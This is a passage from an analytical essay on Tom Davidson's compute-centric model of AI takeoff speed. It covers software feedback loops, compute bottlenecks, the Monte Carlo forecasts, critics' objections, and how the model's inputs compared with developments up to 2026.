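Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives 0.04 years, or about two weeks; the report's figure is about a month. Both figures ignore the penalty for working in parallel, which could be large with 5,000 times as many researchers. If research output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, progress is about 70 times faster, not 5,000 times. By the same rule, the research done before AGI uses up fewer of the easy discoveries, so a doubling has become 10 times harder instead of 100. The first doubling would still take only three to four months.

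Better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more AGIs, which improve the algorithms further. Whether this speeds up progress depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose 1,000 AGIs take a year to double cumulative research. If *r* is 1.25, software is now 2.4 times better and the chips can run about 2,400 AGIs. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about ten months. If *r* is 0.8, the chips can run about 1,700 AGIs and the next doubling takes 14 months. When *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any new chips, at least until the returns get worse. Davidson called this a "software-only singularity" and thought it more likely than not.

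Davidson's estimate of *r*, 1.25, isn't far above the threshold, and he expected *r* to fall over time. The estimate would be 2.5 without the discount he took from Cotra, and his simulations allow values as low as 0.8. The case for runaway software progress therefore depends heavily on how well results from ImageNet apply to AGI. The parallel penalty makes less difference here because the historical figures already reflect it.

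Davidson listed other reasons why progress might be slower. Researchers might have to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. If AGI took less than 1e28 FLOP to train, there might not be enough chips to run a large AGI workforce. But he expected AI to be speeding up chip design and production by then too, and he still thought superintelligence would take less than a year.

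One commenter on the draft raised an obstacle missing from Davidson's list. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which might take them to human level and somewhat beyond. To get much further, they might need an even larger body of work by minds better than ours, including new science and engineering. Producing it would take a great deal of thought and physical experiments that can't be rushed, and the problem would recur at each higher level. This objection is serious for fields such as biology, which depend on experiments, but weaker for mathematics and programming, where AI can generate its own problems and check many of the answers automatically. Since software research is largely programming, a shortage of data might delay full superintelligence without stopping the feedback loop in software.

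### Can research labour replace compute?

In a 2025 report, Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that AI could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which algorithms improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They assumed an elasticity of substitution of one between research labour and compute (rho = 0), so a shortage of compute would never cap progress. Critics replied that AI research depends on experiments, so even a large number of AGIs would need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that good ideas get harder to find.

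Epoch AI had made this objection more precise using an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval for American manufacturing, equivalent to a rho of about −0.4. Epoch thought that a bottleneck of this strength would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he described as a rough research note. If labour and compute have equal weight and compute stays fixed, the fastest possible progress, compared with the current speed, is:

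maximum speed = 2^(1/−rho)

With rho at −0.4, unlimited researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. Economists' estimates of rho for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speedup at between about 2 and 100 times. Davidson thought a cap below 10 was implausible and even 30 seemed low, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the bad ones early. So he put rho between −0.2 and 0.

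Davidson had several reasons to distrust the economic estimates. They come from situations where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by a factor of about two, while AGI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find methods that suit the workers and equipment they have. Davidson thought fast-thinking AGIs might reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

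Davidson's most direct argument was that research needs experiments, and that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A critic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that their number doesn't rise. Davidson replied that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs had grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms had kept improving.

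This is good evidence that AI research doesn't strictly need near-frontier experiments. But total compute grew quickly throughout those ten years, so it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's view that the maximum speeds are implausible is also a judgement, since nobody has seen what millions of AGI researchers could do. His arguments make −0.4 look too pessimistic for AI research, but they don't show that rho is close to zero.

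According to Forethought, rho values of −0.2 and zero give similar results until AI has increased research labour by several orders of magnitude, so limited compute might not slow an explosion until its later stages. Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. This estimate is more cautious than his 2023 expectation of a software-only singularity might suggest, although 5 orders of magnitude in a year is also a demanding test.

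Epoch AI also released GATE, its own economic model of AI automation, in 2025. In a review in Epoch's *Comments from Ryan*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought GATE improved on Davidson's treatment of investment because it models how AI earns money that companies can spend on new chip factories. But he found it inadequate on the most important questions about takeoff, including how AI gets better at research with more training, how returns fall as software nears its limits, and whether very capable AI could build chip factories much faster. As far as he could tell, GATE's assumptions were equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance.

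When Greenblatt ran GATE online, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He had spent only about three hours on the review and wasn't sure whether different settings would fix the problem. If he was right about the assumptions, GATE's slower results are weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because the model leaves out the kind of AI that would cause one.

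## The forecast, its critics and the record since

Almost every input to the Full Takeoff Model is a guess, so Davidson had Epoch run it 10,000 times with different inputs, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. For each input, he chose a best guess, a "conservative" value that makes takeoff slower, and an "aggressive" value that makes it faster. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and the rest between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so if a half ran from 1 to 100, a value below 10 was as likely as one above it.

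The training requirement was an exception. Davidson took its distribution from Bio Anchors, moved it up by one order of magnitude and cut from 10% to 4% the chance that AGI would take more compute than evolution did.

He also linked inputs he expected to go together, so if spending on software research grew fast in a run, spending on chips usually did too. A high training requirement made a wide gap more likely, because AGI might need a compute-intensive kind of training that 20%-AI didn't. It also made fast growth in investment less likely, since spending would start from a higher base. Davidson suspected he had made these links too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes, although the limits on each input work in the other direction.

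The table gives the results, with Davidson's own estimates in the last column. "Low requirement" is a second analysis with a median training requirement of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36.

| Percentile | Takeoff (years) | Year of 100%-AI | Takeoff, low requirement | Year of 100%-AI, low requirement | Takeoff, Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2029.6 | 0.5 | 2027 | 0.3 |
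| 20% | 1.2 | 2032.7 | 0.7 | 2028.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 2043.3 | 1.7 | 2033.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 2070.3 | 3.9 | 2044.1 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 2100 or later | 6.1 | 2054.9 | 20 |

Each column is ranked separately, so a row doesn't represent a single scenario. The simulated takeoff times also exclude runs that hadn't reached full automation by 2100, at least a tenth of the runs in the main analysis. In most of these runs, AGI is very hard to build and takeoff would be slow, so including them would extend the range at the slow end.

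With every input at its best guess, takeoff lasts about five years, but the median of the 10,000 runs is about three. One reason is that some draws combined a low training requirement for AGI with a wide gap, which implies that AI should already be doing a noticeable share of the world's work. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program kept the training requirement and drew the other inputs again. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and takeoff to about four years. The other year comes from runs in which AI research is much easier to automate than other work, so AI is already doing most of that research when takeoff starts. If takeoff is instead measured from when AI can do 20% of research tasks to when it can do all of them, the median is 4.3 years.

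The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on Epoch's site gives slightly different medians, 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for AGI, counting only runs that reach AGI before 2100. The difference is much smaller than the spread within either version.

Most of the acceleration comes just before full automation. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for software is 2.9 years. Two years before, it is 1.2 years, and one year before, it is about ten weeks. By then, world output doubles in 0.7 years, though Davidson thought the output figures were too high because the model doesn't include delays in deploying AI.

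Davidson adjusted the simulation results in two ways to reach his own view. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump, and he made takeoff about 30% longer overall to account for the lags and frictions discussed earlier. These adjustments nearly cancel out at the median and widen the range on both sides. He allowed for ordinary testing before release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as developers holding systems back for more than six months for fear of a catastrophe.

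### Why a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner

In the simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when AGI arrives earlier. If AGI takes little compute to train, the compute gap between the start of takeoff and AGI can't be very wide. The largest training run also still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can cross much of the gap by using more chips.

But if the training requirement stays fixed and only the gap changes, the relationship reverses. With a requirement of 1e36 FLOP, a gap of 4 OOMs puts 20%-AI at 1e32 and a gap of 6 puts it at 1e30, which developers reach years earlier. AI then attracts money and does research sooner, so developers also reach 1e36 sooner, even though going from 20% to 100% takes longer. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that making takeoff two years shorter in this way delays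 100%-AI by three years.

Early help from AI also explains most of the difference from Bio Anchors. For a training requirement of about 1e36 FLOP and a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, Davidson's model gives 2044 and Bio Anchors gives 2050. For about 1e39 FLOP and a gap of 6, the dates are 2050 and 2062. Davidson came to think that a delay in AGI until 2060 would probably take both a high training requirement and a narrow gap, since otherwise weaker AI systems would speed up progress too much.

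A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum examined the code and found that the gap between 20%-AI and AGI also sets how much compute AI needs for the *first* 20% of tasks. If the requirement for AGI rises from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP while 20%-AI stays at 1e32, the code cuts the compute needed for 5% of tasks to about a twelfth and moves wake-up roughly two and a half years earlier. It is strange that raising the requirement for the hardest tasks should lower it for the easiest. Davidson had a reason for some connection, since tasks that lie close together in difficulty above 20% probably do so below it too. Still, the critic showed that another equally plausible curve removes the effect on wake-up.

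The critic also argued that the rule fails if whatever slows takeoff affects other parts of the model. For example, if firms find AI hard to fit into complicated work, research labs might too. When the critic widened the gap to 7 OOMs, tightened the bottleneck in research and switched off the trade-off between training and thinking time, takeoff became slower and AGI came later. I think Davidson's rule holds for the gap alone, but evidence that takeoff will be slow usually applies to more than the gap, so it isn't automatically a reason to expect AGI sooner.

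### What forecasters did with the model

Epoch AI's website has a "playground" for trying out different inputs, as well as reports on the Monte Carlo analyses and on which inputs matter most. Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap, the penalty for research in parallel and the returns to software research. Next came how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much unautomated tasks hold research back, and how far thinking time can replace training.

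In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer pointed out that this kind of ranking can mislead, because an input that hardly matters when the others are set to their best-guess values may matter a great deal when they are set differently. The reviewer wanted the effect of each input, and of each pair of inputs, averaged over all values of the others.

Kokotajlo called Davidson's model the best in the world for now, expected later work to build on it, and urged everyone to spend ten minutes changing its settings. He set the training requirement to 3e29 FLOP, the gap to 2 orders of magnitude, and software returns to 2.5, which was Davidson's figure before he halved it. In the resulting forecast, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and a singularity follows in mid-2028.

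This was close to a story about the next five years that Kokotajlo had written almost two years before. He had used the Bio Anchors framework with the same 3e29 when he wrote the story, so the match shows that his views were consistent, which is useful to know, but it isn't independent evidence for 2028.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong reply to a 2026 post by Scott Alexander, reports that Kokotajlo said the scenario *AI 2027* drew on Davidson's model, but with Kokotajlo's own estimate of the compute needed for AGI instead of the one from Bio Anchors. Liu and Writer explained the model to a wider public in a Rational Animations video. In a later review comment on Davidson's LessWrong post, a reader called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

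Alexander's 2023 review was friendly but more suspicious. He liked that Davidson had taken a decades-old, unresolved argument about whether physical bottlenecks would hold back a superintelligence and turned it into a number anyone could change. He also found that he could easily shift the date of AGI, but it was hard to remove the explosion at the end without extreme settings or the "conservative" preset.

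The forecast date of 2043 bothered Alexander because it closely matched prevailing opinion at the time. A model with dozens of uncertain inputs gives its builder many chances to reconsider whichever ones produce a silly answer, and the answer that seems least silly is the one everybody already believes. Alexander didn't accuse Davidson of deliberately steering the model toward that date. He trusted the forecast of a three-year takeoff more, because it sounded rather crazy and there was no prevailing opinion for it to match.

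An engineer on the project later wrote that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT's release. So Davidson wasn't following the excitement that ChatGPT caused. He could still have followed the opinions of 2021, and the model's results can't show whether he did.

### Five arguments for a later date

In December 2023 Trent Kannegieter published *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, the longest argument for expecting delays. He accepted the model's central feedback loop but gave five reasons to think it would run more slowly than Davidson forecast.

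One objection concerned training data. AI-written text was filling the internet, and models trained on it can lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Copyright lawsuits might also force developers to delete datasets, or even models. Davidson replied that synthetic data might be better than random internet text. Kannegieter agreed that this would help if the data accurately reflected the real world.

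Kannegieter also argued that no amount of compute would give 2020-era models common sense or abstract reasoning, so people would stay in charge of safety-critical jobs and use AI as a tool until there was a new breakthrough. Davidson thought abstraction might come with scale, but accepted that full automation might need new algorithms, for example for memory. Later reasoning models have made much of Kannegieter's argument out of date, but they also depend on new training methods, which partly supports his view that more than compute was needed.

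Kannegieter thought that where the model has automation doubling GDP, it might multiply GDP by closer to 1.5, which would leave less money for chips and research. Davidson conceded that his GDP assumptions were "aggressive and unrealistic". He didn't think this mattered much, because the share of GDP that people invest in AI can grow far more than GDP itself. It would matter, however, if slow growth delayed wake-up.

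The most detailed argument was about the parallel penalty. Kannegieter thought that rival firms and governments would duplicate each other's work and that hype would attract investors who couldn't tell good research from bad. With the playground's best-guess preset, changing the setting from 0.7 to 0.1 (a much heavier penalty) moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. The preset's 2040 date isn't comparable with the Monte Carlo median of 2043. Kokotajlo found that the same change added only two years with the aggressive preset and three with his own settings. He also doubted that the penalty should apply when AI makes each researcher twice as fast, since that doesn't increase the number of people working in parallel.

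Davidson added that part of the penalty for human research comes from hiring weaker researchers as a field grows, while the millionth copy of an AI is as good as the first. And if working in parallel is very inefficient, a lab can run fewer copies at higher speed. These replies are convincing for AI labour in the later stages, but they are a weaker answer to Kannegieter's point about the money and human researchers added before then.

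His last argument was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the bulk of the most advanced chips, would set AI back by about 20 months. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a full-scale invasion a 40% chance by 2035. That makes the expected delay at most about eight months, which is small next to the decades between the model's 20th and 80th percentiles.

### The record to late 2026

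The reviewer wanted the model tested, and proposed starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions for the next ten years with what happened, though Davidson had probably chosen some inputs with that decade in mind. The reviewer also suggested picking out the earliest surprising predictions, for around 2027, so that people would know early whether to trust the rest. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, and expected events to differ substantially from the forecast.

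By 2026 there was enough data to check some of the inputs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published that February, Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had both been close on how much developers would spend and how fast FLOP per dollar would improve. He gave them credit for more or less predicting the boom in data centres. But both had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year when it had improved by about 200% a year (tripling annually).

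These comparisons are the fairest test because they use the same quantities as the model. The mistake about algorithms was also avoidable. Davidson had followed Cotra in discounting the measured rate of progress, and he noted in 2023 that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year doubles in under eight months, while most of the measurements he discounted showed a doubling time of one to two years.

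The tripling, combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in computing power, makes effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year, or slightly more than one OOM. If that continued from the 3e24 FLOP of the largest run when Davidson was writing, training runs would reach his level for 20%-AI (1e32) around 2030 and his level for AGI (1e36) around 2034. The AGI date is about ten years earlier than in his best-guess run, and it assumes the same training requirement and no further acceleration from AI. The gap shows how much his dates depended on this single input. The 2034 date isn't a forecast, because spending can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely.

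Faster software progress does not by itself show that the returns to software research are much higher than Davidson assumed. Returns depend on progress *per unit of effort*, and software may have improved faster because far more people and computers were working on it. Much higher returns would make a software-only singularity more likely.

Wake-up, the moment in the model when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, is harder to check. The model placed it around 2034, which Alexander already thought much too late in 2023, and the boom in data centres supports him. But we can't tell from spending figures whether investors moved before AI reached that threshold, in which case Davidson set it too high, or AI reached it years early.
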